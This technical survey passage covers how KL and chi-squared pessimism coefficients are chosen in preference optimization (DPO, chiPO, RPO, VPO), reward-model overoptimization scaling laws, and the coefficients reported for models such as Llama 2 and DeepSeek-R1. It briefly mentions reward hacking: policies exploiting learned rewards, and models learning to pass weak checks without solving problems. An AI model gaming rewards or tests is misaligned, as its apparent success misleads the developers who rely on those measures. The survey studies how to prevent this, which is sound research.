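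The next table uses C = 25 and ε = 0.02, with all constants set to 1, so the first term is 0.1 for every β. The last column gives the bound relative to the reference policy, ε + ε²/β, which follows from the same proof because the penalty is zero for the reference policy.

| β | βC | ε²/β | Sum of the two | Bound relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
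| 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.03 |

The best value is β = ε/√C = 0.004. Relative to this comparator, a β that is too large or too small by a factor of k multiplies the sum by (k + 1/k)/2. A factor of two multiplies it by 1.25, and a factor of ten multiplies it by about 5, which is enough to make the bound vacuous if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Relative to the reference policy, only a small β is dangerous, just as only a small c was.

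The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. Setting β = ε doesn't require knowing C and still gives a guarantee for every comparator, but the loss then grows in proportion to C instead of √C. In the table, the sum is 0.52 at β = ε, compared with 0.20 at the best β. With C = 10,000, it would be about 50 times the sum at the best β.

Huang and colleagues also prove that some β achieves the √C rate for all comparators at once when a class of reward functions generates the policies. A developer could find this β by finding the policy that maximizes V(π) − ε√C(π) and tuning β to that policy's coverage, but this requires knowing the true value of every policy. Huang and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear how to select the ideal β from data. If the developer instead trains a policy for each β in a grid and selects one, the problem becomes how to compare the trained policies.

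Even β = ε requires a value for ε, and the theorem's bound on ε is

V_max · e^(2R) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and V_max bounds the reward gaps implied by these policies. With R = 1, V_max = 2 and the logarithm equal to 1,000, the bound is about 1.9 for 60,000 comparisons. Reducing it to the table's 0.02 would take about 550 million comparisons. χPO therefore removes the need to know C, but its bound requires a very large dataset in this example, and its prescribed β still depends on the reward range and the complexity of the class.

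### Why a KL weight may have no good setting

With a KL penalty alone, a β small enough to let the policy learn from well-covered responses may also let it exploit reward errors on rare ones. Huang and colleagues compare how much the optimal policy can increase a response's probability relative to the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and R, the factor can reach about e^(R/β) under KL but only about 1 + R/β under χPO's mixed penalty, up to constants. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

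Suppose the reference policy gives some response one time in 10,000, and the fitted reward wrongly assigns it 1 and every other response 0. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularized policy gives this response 69% of the time, while the policy with the mixed penalty gives it 0.09% of the time.

Raising the KL weight to 0.42 would also limit the factor to 11, but it would weaken learning where the data are good. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and their rewards are correctly estimated as 1 and 0, the KL-regularized policy at β = 0.42 still gives the worse response 8% of the time. With the mixed penalty at β = 0.1, this falls to 0.03%. The chi-squared term has little effect on the choice between common responses but strongly limits rare ones.

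The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence matters only if training moves the policy far from the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that KL has strictly worse worst-case guarantees than chi-squared, but that the two differ little when the policy class allows only small departures from the reference policy.

### An example in which no β rescues DPO

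Huang and colleagues build a formal counterexample from this weakness. Its simplest version has one prompt, four responses and a class of two reward functions, one of which is the true reward.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reward under the wrong function |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

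The probability that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in n comparisons is at least 6%, and about 13.5% for large n. When this happens, the two functions fit the data equally well, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one. No method could identify a₁ as the best response from such data. But a₀ has a coverage coefficient of 2 and the same reward under both functions, so a good method should do about as well as always giving a₀.

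The following table shows what happens with n = 1,000 when the fitted reward is the wrong function.

| Method | β | Probability of a₂ | Loss relative to a₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.032 | nearly 100% | 0.50 |
| DPO | 0.072 | 50% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 0.145 | 3% | 0.03 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.13 |
| χPO | 0.032 | 0.8% | 0.004 |

At the smallest β, DPO moves nearly all the probability to a response that no annotator saw. This lowers the probability of every response in the data, including the preferred ones, an effect several groups have reported in real DPO training. At β = 0.5, DPO barely shifts probability toward a₂ but leaves too much on a₃.

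With this prompt alone, DPO has a fairly good setting at β = 1/log n, or about 0.145 at n = 1,000. The full proof therefore adds a second prompt, equally common and with the same reference probabilities. On the second prompt, a₀ has a reward of log 2/(2 log n), about 0.05 for the same n, and the other responses have zero. If β is at least 1/(2 log n), the penalty outweighs this advantage, and DPO gives a₀ at most two thirds of the time on the second prompt. If β is smaller, DPO favors a₂ on the first prompt.

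If the data omit a₁ and a₂ and the tie goes the wrong way, the loss is at least 1/16 for β up to 1/(2 log n), and at least about 0.04/log n for any larger β. Halving the 0.04/log n bound requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from a thousand to a million. With β proportional to 1/√n, the bound on χPO's loss shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

The result also covers the practical version of RPO, for any weight η on the imitation loss. By symmetry, the policies derived from the two reward functions imitate the reference policy equally well, so the imitation loss doesn't favor either one. RPO's original max-min problem doesn't fail in this way. The practical version swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which is valid for a convex reward class but not for a class of two functions, and tuning η can't restore the guarantee lost in the swap.

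The practical importance of this result is less clear. The reference probabilities and one of the rewards change with n, so the proof uses a different hard problem for each dataset size and doesn't show that DPO fails on a fixed problem as data accumulate. It also assumes unfavorable tie-breaking, and at n = 1,000 the lower bound for large β is only about 0.006. Huang and colleagues found χPO less sensitive to β than DPO in a small language-model experiment, but that finding doesn't depend on this construction.

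### When the target includes the penalty

So far, the loss has been a shortfall in true reward. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the shortfall in the regularized objective, which is the true reward minus β times the divergence. It therefore compares the learned policy with the best policy for that β.

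Under this measure, the data needed to reach a loss of τ grows like 1/(βτ) when τ is small, while guaranteeing the same loss on the true reward generally requires data that grows like 1/τ². The regularized objective curves downward around its maximum, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of that error.

With KL regularization, Zhao and colleagues obtain this rate by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the fitted reward. They bound the loss by 1/β times the average squared reward error under some policy between the optimal and the learned one, which the data may not cover. But if the penalized reward never exceeds the true one, this average is largest under the optimal policy, so only that policy's coverage matters. Their lower bound shows that some dependence on its coverage is unavoidable.

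With a chi-squared penalty, the bound involves only the average squared error on the reference policy's own responses. The data come from those responses, so the method needs neither a pessimistic reward nor any assumption about coverage. Zhao and colleagues compared this penalty with KL on simulated bandits and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In the simulations, poorer coverage increased the loss under KL but made little difference under chi-squared. On MNIST, the gap under KL was considerable in small samples and shrank as the data grew, while under chi-squared it disappeared quickly.

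Coverage still matters under chi-squared, because the target already includes the penalty. The shortfall in true reward relative to any comparator is at most the regularized loss plus β times the comparator's divergence from the reference policy. For chi-squared, this sum is about ε²/β + β(C − 1)/2, which matches the two β-dependent terms of χPO's bound.

A developer therefore can't use the regularized loss to choose β. That loss corresponds to the ε²/β column in the table for χPO, which keeps falling as β rises, even where the total bound gets worse. At a very large β, the reference policy is nearly optimal for the regularized objective, so a method that learns nothing has almost no regularized loss.

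For KL, the added term is often much smaller. For the earlier response with reference probability 1/100, it is 4.6β, compared with 49.5β under chi-squared. The difficulty is the regularized loss. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), methods without pessimism reach the fast rate only if the data cover all policies or the data requirement includes a factor exponential in 1/β, whereas with pessimism the dependence on 1/β is polynomial. If the exponential factor were exactly e^(1/β), it would be 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

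Using a KL weight without a separate uncertainty penalty is thus easiest to defend when β is large relative to the range of rewards, but that is also where the policy improves least on the reference. The theory is still incomplete for problems with several actions in a row, and *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether a learner needs pessimism at all when β is large.

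## How is the coefficient chosen in practice?

Practitioners usually choose the coefficient by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best results. Theorists who run experiments often keep the theoretical formula's dependence on dimension and sample size and tune the constant in front. Language model developers tune a KL or DPO weight on benchmarks, or remove the KL term.

### A constant tuned against a known reward

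*Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) studies rewards that depend on both the user and the response. The reward is xᵀΘφ, where x describes the user, φ describes the response, and Θ is an unknown matrix. The paper assumes that Θ has a low rank r, which cuts the number of unknown weights from d_x·d_φ to about (d_x + d_φ)r. Its method estimates the low-dimensional subspace, builds a confidence set inside it, and maximizes the worst-case value.

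Their lemma gives the radius

(1/γ) · [√(C₃ · ((d_x + d_φ)r + log(1/δ))/(N − N₀)) + a term for the error in the subspace],

where N₀ is the number of comparisons that go into estimating the subspace, C₃ is an unspecified constant, and γ is the minimum curvature from the linear theory. For the experiments they use

C₂ · √((d_x + d_φ)r/(N − N₀))

and treat C₂ as a hyperparameter. They tried 1, 5 and 10. At 1 the method gained little from pessimism, and at 10 it was too conservative, so they used 5 in all their experiments.

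The main simulations have 10 actions, 20 user features, 29 response features and between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. Most of the comparisons are between the same two actions, and a parameter controls how imbalanced the data are. The greedy policy did worst at every level of imbalance, and the low-rank pessimistic policy's advantage grew as the imbalance increased. Lee and colleagues could measure each policy's loss because they had generated the true rewards. Their second test uses real prompts and responses from eight language models, but the users and the reward matrix are again simulated. A developer with only a preference dataset doesn't have the true rewards, so couldn't choose C₂ this way.

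Lee and colleagues state that the choice of C₂ affects only finite-sample behavior and leaves the guarantees intact up to universal constants. This is true only if C₂ is large enough for the confidence set to contain the true weights. C₂ also has to include the factor 1/γ, which isn't a universal constant because it depends on the range of rewards. With the feature and weight bounds from the main simulations, 1/γ is about 6 × 10²⁹. The reward gaps in the comparisons never exceed about 3.5, and for a gap of that size the inverse curvature is only about 34.

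A large-sample approximation gives a more realistic check. Twenty of the response features describe only the prompt, so they cancel in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The data therefore identify only 78 of the 138 weights in the reduced problem. Since each comparison contributes a curvature of at most 1/4, the typical distance between the fitted and true weights is at least √(4 · 78/N), or about 17.7/√N. If the radius is calculated from all N comparisons, it is 12.1/√N at C₂ = 1, which is almost always too small to include the true weights, and 60.6/√N at C₂ = 5, which is probably large enough.

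The guarantee plausibly covers C₂ = 5, the value they used, but not C₂ = 1, the smallest they tried. C₂ = 1 might still give sensible decisions, because ranking ten actions requires much less than bounding 78 weights at once. The value 5 is specific to this simulation, and larger reward gaps would require a larger C₂.

The experiments also depart from the lemma's assumption that separate parts of the data determine the subspace and the confidence set. Using all the data for both worked best in simulation, so Lee and colleagues did the same in their other experiments.

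### A theoretical rate with a tuned weight

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid an explicit confidence set. Their method, VPO, fits the reward by minimizing

ℓ(r) + α · J*(r),

where ℓ is the negative log-likelihood summed over the comparisons and J*(r) is the highest KL-regularized value that any policy can reach under r. The second term penalizes reward functions that promise a high value, so a larger α means more pessimism. The objective is closely related to RPO's, with α in the role of Nη.

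Their theorem sets α = √N, without a reward bound or a dimension in the formula. The unknowns have moved into the error bound. One part of it grows like α(3 + e^C)κ²/N and another falls like 1/α, where C bounds the size of the reward weights and κ measures how poorly the data cover the learned policy. Balancing these two parts gives

α = √N / (κ · √(3 + e^C)),

which is about √N/12 for C = 5 and κ = 1. Nobody can evaluate this formula before training, because κ depends on the learned policy, and the learned policy depends on α.

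Like RPO's objective, this one can be rewritten as the DPO loss plus an imitation loss, here with weight αβ. For their offline experiments, Cen and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and paired each correct answer with each incorrect one. They took β = 0.1 from preliminary experiments with DPO, tried α from 0.01 to 10, and used α = 1. They tuned the hyperparameters of all methods on a validation set, where the correct answers are known.

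As with RPO's η, how α = 1 compares with the theorem's value depends on how the code normalizes the likelihood. The training split has 1,119 questions, which make about 3,400 pairs, so √N is about 58. If the code sums the likelihood over the whole dataset, as the equations do, the theorem's value is √N, and α = 1 is about 58 times smaller. If the code averages the likelihood, as training in small batches usually does, the theorem's value becomes 1/√N, and α = 1 is about 58 times larger.

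DPO's accuracy fell sharply after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held up over all 3,000. But the imitation loss in this experiment trains the model directly on the correct answers. That could raise accuracy even if uncertainty about the reward played no part, so the result is weak evidence that α set the right amount of pessimism. Cen and colleagues leave rules for choosing α without prior information to future work. The theorem gives the form of the objective, but α was tuned by experiment, as η was in RPO.

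### Coefficients in model reports

Developers report coefficients for several training methods. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) both use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO and later PPO on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

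Newer reports that use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) include *Magistral* (Mistral AI, 2025), *Olmo 3* (Team Olmo, 2025), and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group average.

| Model | Method | Coefficient | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GRPO | Varies by domain, sometimes zero | Performance in each domain |
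| Olmo 3 | GRPO variant | No KL term | No overoptimization or instability without it |
| Magistral | GRPO | No KL term | The policy moved far away regardless, and the reference model cost compute |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO | 0.001 | Not explained |
| Tülu 3 | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | Average score on development benchmarks |
| Tülu 3 | PPO, verifiable rewards | 0.01 to 0.1 tried | Development benchmarks |
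| Llama 2 | PPO | 0.01 (7B and 13B), 0.005 (34B and 70B) | Not explained |
| InstructGPT | PPO | 0.02 | A sweep, with quality ratings and public benchmarks |

The nonzero values differ by a factor of up to 5,000, but they aren't on a common scale, so the ratio between two values doesn't show how much more cautiously one model was trained than the other. When developers explain a choice, they mostly cite how the trained models performed, which is information the original preference dataset doesn't contain. None of these reports derives its coefficient from a confidence radius.

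### Choosing a distance instead

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL distances from the reference policy. This made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target distance and let a controller adjust β:

e = (current KL − target KL)/target KL, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2,

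new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

β rises when the policy is too far from the reference, which makes e positive, and falls when the policy is too close. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

In the idealized case where the fitted rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the KL-regularized optimum has a divergence of s²/(2β²). A controller with a target divergence of K therefore settles at β = s/√(2K), which is about 0.22 for s = 1 and K = 10. If all the rewards are doubled, the controller doubles β and the policy stays the same.

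The developer still has to choose the target, which, like a fixed β, doesn't adapt to the accuracy of the reward model. The controller can also push a policy away from the reference to fit noise. Suppose that on some set of prompts the fitted rewards barely differ, with s = 0.1, and that the differences are mostly noise. A fixed β of 0.22 would keep the divergence at about 0.1. The controller would lower β to about 0.022 to reach the target of 10, and the policy would then exploit the noise. Treating the target as a cap would avoid this, if β could fall only while the policy is within the limit and never below a set minimum. But the minimum is another coefficient to choose.

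### Training without a KL term

Removing the KL term, as the reports on Magistral and Olmo 3 describe, is part of a wider practice in training for reasoning. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, also remove it, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Removing it also saves the compute needed to run the reference model.

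A small KL coefficient is easier to justify with verifiable rewards than in RLHF. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, it stays accurate however unusual the response becomes. The KL term still helps preserve readable language and skills that the training tasks don't exercise, but it isn't needed to guard against errors in a fitted reward. Flawed checks are an exception, since a model can learn to pass a weak test without solving the problem.

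A learned reward becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the preference data, so the same argument doesn't apply. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a 1,700-step stage that mixes both kinds of reward. The developers used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 steps, because they found that longer training on it could lead to reward hacking, a form of overoptimization. Limiting the number of steps limited how far the policy moved while training on a learned reward, which is what pessimism usually limits.

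*Olmo 3* is a partial counterexample, because its training without a KL term also includes general chat, where the reward is learned too and comes from another language model that judges the responses. But we can't conclude from a single training recipe on a mixture of tasks that the KL term is unnecessary when a model trains mainly on a reward fitted to a fixed set of preferences.

Another option is to replace the KL penalty with a different form of caution, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does with a learned reward. Its method measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy under each reward function within a budget δ of the fitted one, and minimizes the largest shortfall. At its best point in training, the method reached a gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Maximizing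 the worst-case value instead reached only 0.79, so some forms of pessimism can do worse than ordinary training when they replace the KL penalty.

The budget δ is itself a pessimism coefficient, and the method uses the KL divergence to adjust it as the policy drifts. In the exact theory, a very large δ leads to a uniform policy over all possible responses, which for a language model would mean random text. A very large KL weight instead returns the reference policy. Setting δ too high can therefore be harmful, although the practical algorithm works with sampled responses and may never come near the uniform policy.

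### Why a coefficient doesn't transfer

A KL weight β converts divergence into units of reward, so its effect depends on the units of both. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and their fitted rewards are 3 and 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response with probability e²/(1 + e²), or 88%. Dividing all rewards by 4 preserves the ranking but shrinks the gap to 0.5, so at β = 1 the probability of the better response falls to 62%. Restoring 88% requires β = 0.25. In general, if the rewards are multiplied by k, β must also be multiplied by k to keep the same policy.

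Developers routinely rescale rewards. Touvron and colleagues standardized the reward model's scores, partly to balance them against the KL penalty, so their coefficient of 0.01 applies to standardized scores. A multiplier c on a width has no units, so it doesn't need to change when the reward is rescaled, as long as the width is rescaled too.

GRPO commonly divides the rewards for each group of responses to a prompt by their standard deviation s. In the original reward units, a coefficient of β then becomes βs, which varies by prompt. If s is 1 for one prompt and 0.1 for another, the penalty on the second is effectively ten times weaker. With a learned reward, small differences within a group may be mostly estimation error, so the penalty can be weakest where the reward is least informative.

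DPO has no separate reward model to rescale, but the preferences set the scale of the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins 90% of its comparisons has a reward advantage of 2.2, and one that wins 60% has an advantage of 0.4. At β = 0.1, fitting these win rates exactly means changing the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities by 22 and 4, respectively. The same β therefore allows much larger changes on a dataset with consistent annotators than on one with noisy annotators.

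Length matters because the divergence of a response is the sum of the divergences at each token. If each token contributes 0.02, the divergence is 2 for a response of 100 tokens and 200 for a chain of reasoning with 10,000 tokens. At β = 0.01, the penalties are 0.02 and 2. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the second penalty is twice that reward, which helps explain why developers use very small coefficients, or none, when they train models to reason at length.

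Some code subtracts the average divergence per token instead of the sum. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a coefficient of 0.01 on the average is equivalent to 0.00001 on the sum, if the code doesn't also divide the reward term by length. The β of 5 in *Tülu 3* is large for a similar reason. Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, so a β of 5 acts like a β in ordinary DPO of 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens and 0.01 for responses of 500.

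The reference policy can also change during training. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained only on verifiable rewards, the developers replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps. The KL term then limits how far the policy moves between replacements, but not how far it moves in total.

Finally, β describes where training would end if it ran to convergence, and many runs stop well before that. Consider an idealized learner that starts at the reference policy and takes natural-gradient steps of size a on the KL-regularized objective. After t steps its policy equals the optimum for a different coefficient,

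β_t = β / (1 − (1 − aβ)^t),

which approaches 1/(at) as β goes to zero. The table gives this effective coefficient for a = 0.01.

| Steps | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.10 |

Setting β to 0.1 rather than zero makes almost no difference after 200 steps, because the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the policy has moved, but it changes the effective coefficient tenfold after 10,000 steps. A developer who copies β from a short run into a long one may lose most of the protection that early stopping provided. Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 2 for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so their published β is only part of what limited the policy.

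## What do overoptimization experiments show about the best coefficient?

The effect of a coefficient copied from another run is uncertain, so the natural test is to train policies with several coefficients and measure the true reward of each. This is expensive with human judgments, because detecting a three-point difference in win rate near 50% takes about 4,400 comparisons for each policy. Many researchers therefore replace the annotators with a reward model, called the gold reward. They use it to label the comparisons, train a proxy reward model on those labels, and then cheaply score every resulting policy with the gold reward.

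Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this design to measure the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold reward was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, and separately with PPO without a KL penalty. With both methods, the gold reward first rose and later fell.

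With d = √KL as the distance from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small distances.

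### The cost of missing the best distance

Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives a best distance of a/(2b) for best-of-n and exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The peak gains are a²/(4b) and b · exp(a/b − 1), respectively. The value a/(2b) is the distance at which the best-of-n score peaks, although a figure caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score. At k times the best distance, the policy keeps a fraction k(2 − k) of the peak gain under best-of-n and k(1 − log k) under reinforcement learning, for any a and b.

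| Distance relative to the best | KL relative to the best | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 96% | 98% |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 94% | 97% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | 9 | −300% | −30% |

Errors of 25% in the policy's distance hardly matter, but large errors lose more of the gain when the policy goes too far than when it stops short. In the idealized case from the discussion of KL controllers, halving β doubles the distance. Under reinforcement learning, a β half as large as the best one would then lose 39% of the peak gain, while a β twice as large would lose 15%. χPO's bound relative to a fixed comparator worsens equally for both errors, but the measured curves favor erring toward a larger β.

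Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain why there is a best distance, because it reduces the gain in gold reward but never reverses it. Suppose that the gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, and that the proxy is their sum. Each extra unit of proxy reward then brings half a unit of gold reward on average, however far optimization goes. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline in gold reward must have another cause, and they attribute most of it to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. This agrees with the theory, in which poor coverage makes pessimism necessary.

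### What moves the best distance

With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, a single value of a fitted the reinforcement learning runs for all proxy sizes, while b fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. A policy can therefore be optimized further against a larger reward model before its true reward declines. The best distance is sensitive to b because b appears inside an exponential. For example, if b falls by a sixth, raising a/b from 2.5 to 3, the best divergence rises from 20 to 55 and the best β falls by about 39%.

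Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence, although Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but a and b didn't follow a clean formula as the dataset grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the data didn't help, since the average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. So training a reward model for more epochs is no reason to lower β.

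Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, look for the missing formula. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no policy with a divergence budget K and M comparisons can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

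The first limit holds because a policy within K of the reference can favor high-reward responses only to a limited degree. The second holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the largest of m normal variables exceeds the mean by only about σ√(2 log m). A construction that compares every pair in a fixed set of responses matches the bound up to a constant factor.

They conclude that K should grow like log(pM), which is much slower than the scaling in the theorems discussed earlier. When p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log(1 + 2pM) from 7.1 to 13.3. In the idealized case β is inversely proportional to √K, so if the spread of the fitted rewards stays the same, β should fall by 27%, or by 46% when p = 0.01. RPO's η and χPO's β are proportional to 1/√N for N comparisons, so they would fall by a factor of 22 over the same increase.

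But this model gives only the budget beyond which further optimization stops helping. Its proxy is the average gold reward given the data, so a policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected gold reward, and a larger K never does harm. The claim that a faster-growing budget risks overoptimization therefore needs evidence from experiments with imperfect proxies.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

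The data clearly rule out fast growth, but the exact form is less certain. A line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels for the smallest proxy were noisy. More importantly, choosing a coefficient requires the location of the peak, and the fits describe only its height. The search also ended at a divergence of about 8, so it could not have found a best distance beyond that. The experiments did not train a policy. They used best-of-n and simulated the KL-regularized optimum by reweighting the same 8,192 responses.

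The best KL divergence found with best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Training can change a policy in ways that increase the KL divergence but affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward.

### A KL penalty as early stopping

In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero and observed the policy as it moved away from its starting point. They also compared several penalties, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Under every penalty, the gold reward followed the same curve as a function of the policy's distance from its starting point. A larger penalty made the policy settle earlier on that curve, so its effect resembled stopping training early. At a given distance,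 the penalty increased the proxy reward without measurably increasing the gold reward.

The idealized learner from the discussion of training length shows why a penalty and early stopping can be equivalent. Without a penalty, its effective coefficient is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so its distance from the reference grows linearly with steps and its divergence grows quadratically. Gao and colleagues observed roughly this quadratic growth. If the learner follows the same path for every β, choosing β is equivalent to choosing when to stop, and a developer who stops at the right distance gains nothing from a penalty.

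They caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the initial policy, even when β is zero. Later experiments with other training methods show that policies at similar distances from the initial policy can differ considerably in gold reward.

### Small β in direct alignment

Direct alignment methods such as DPO also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The curve d(a − b·log d) fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Longer answers alone therefore don't explain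 the decline in win rate.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with β set to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They used an eight-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the preferences and score the summaries. At β = 0.01, DPO, length-regularized DPO, and RPO all overoptimized. Their win rates peaked after training on 30 to 40% of the data, then fell as the divergence kept rising. RPO's imitation loss, which is derived from pessimism in theory, didn't prevent this at the weight they used.

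A run with β = 0.01 would look much better if stopped at its peak than after two epochs. Researchers who evaluate only the final policies in a sweep may therefore reject a small β because training ran too long.

Nguyen and colleagues also explain why β loses its hold in offline training. Let ρ be the log-probability ratio log(π/π_ref) of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. For small ρ, the DPO loss is approximately

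log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8.

The linear term rewards the policy for separating the two responses, and the squared term limits that separation. If the responses came from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term would on average point in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. In offline training they come from the reference policy, so the two gradients agree only while the current policy is close to the reference policy. In an example with four responses, the gradients began to diverge as β became small, and could point in opposing directions. Minimizing the squared term can then lower the probability of both responses in the data and raise the probability of responses that no annotator compared.

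Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the current policy's probability of producing both responses to the reference policy's, and caps this weight to limit its variance. (The printed formula takes the maximum of the weight and the cap, which would make the cap a floor, but the text describes a cap.) As the responses in the data become improbable under the current policy, their weights shrink and training slows by itself. At β = 0.01, the policy settled at a distance of about 5.5 (a divergence of about 30) without overoptimizing.

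This stopping point depends on how probable the responses in the data still are, so it reflects coverage but doesn't directly reflect errors in the reward. The cap also acts as another coefficient. Nguyen and colleagues varied it and got the highest win rate, about 92%, at a moderate value.

χPO was the only earlier method that didn't overoptimize at β = 0.01. This agrees with the summarization experiment in which Huang and colleagues found it less sensitive to β than DPO. However, the same β is a much more cautious setting in χPO, whose mixed penalty restrains rare responses far more than KL does, so part of its stability may come from the scale of the penalty.

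In tests on dialogue and instruction following, Nguyen and colleagues used β = 0.05 for every method. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 chose χPO's response over the dataset's preferred response 67.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 74.0% for IS-DPO. χPO had the highest score on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the lowest on MT-Bench. These comparisons don't show which method would do best if each used its own best coefficient.

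### A weight on ensemble disagreement

The coefficient can also multiply the disagreement among several reward models. Aouad and colleagues cite experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues as evidence that such ensembles can reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

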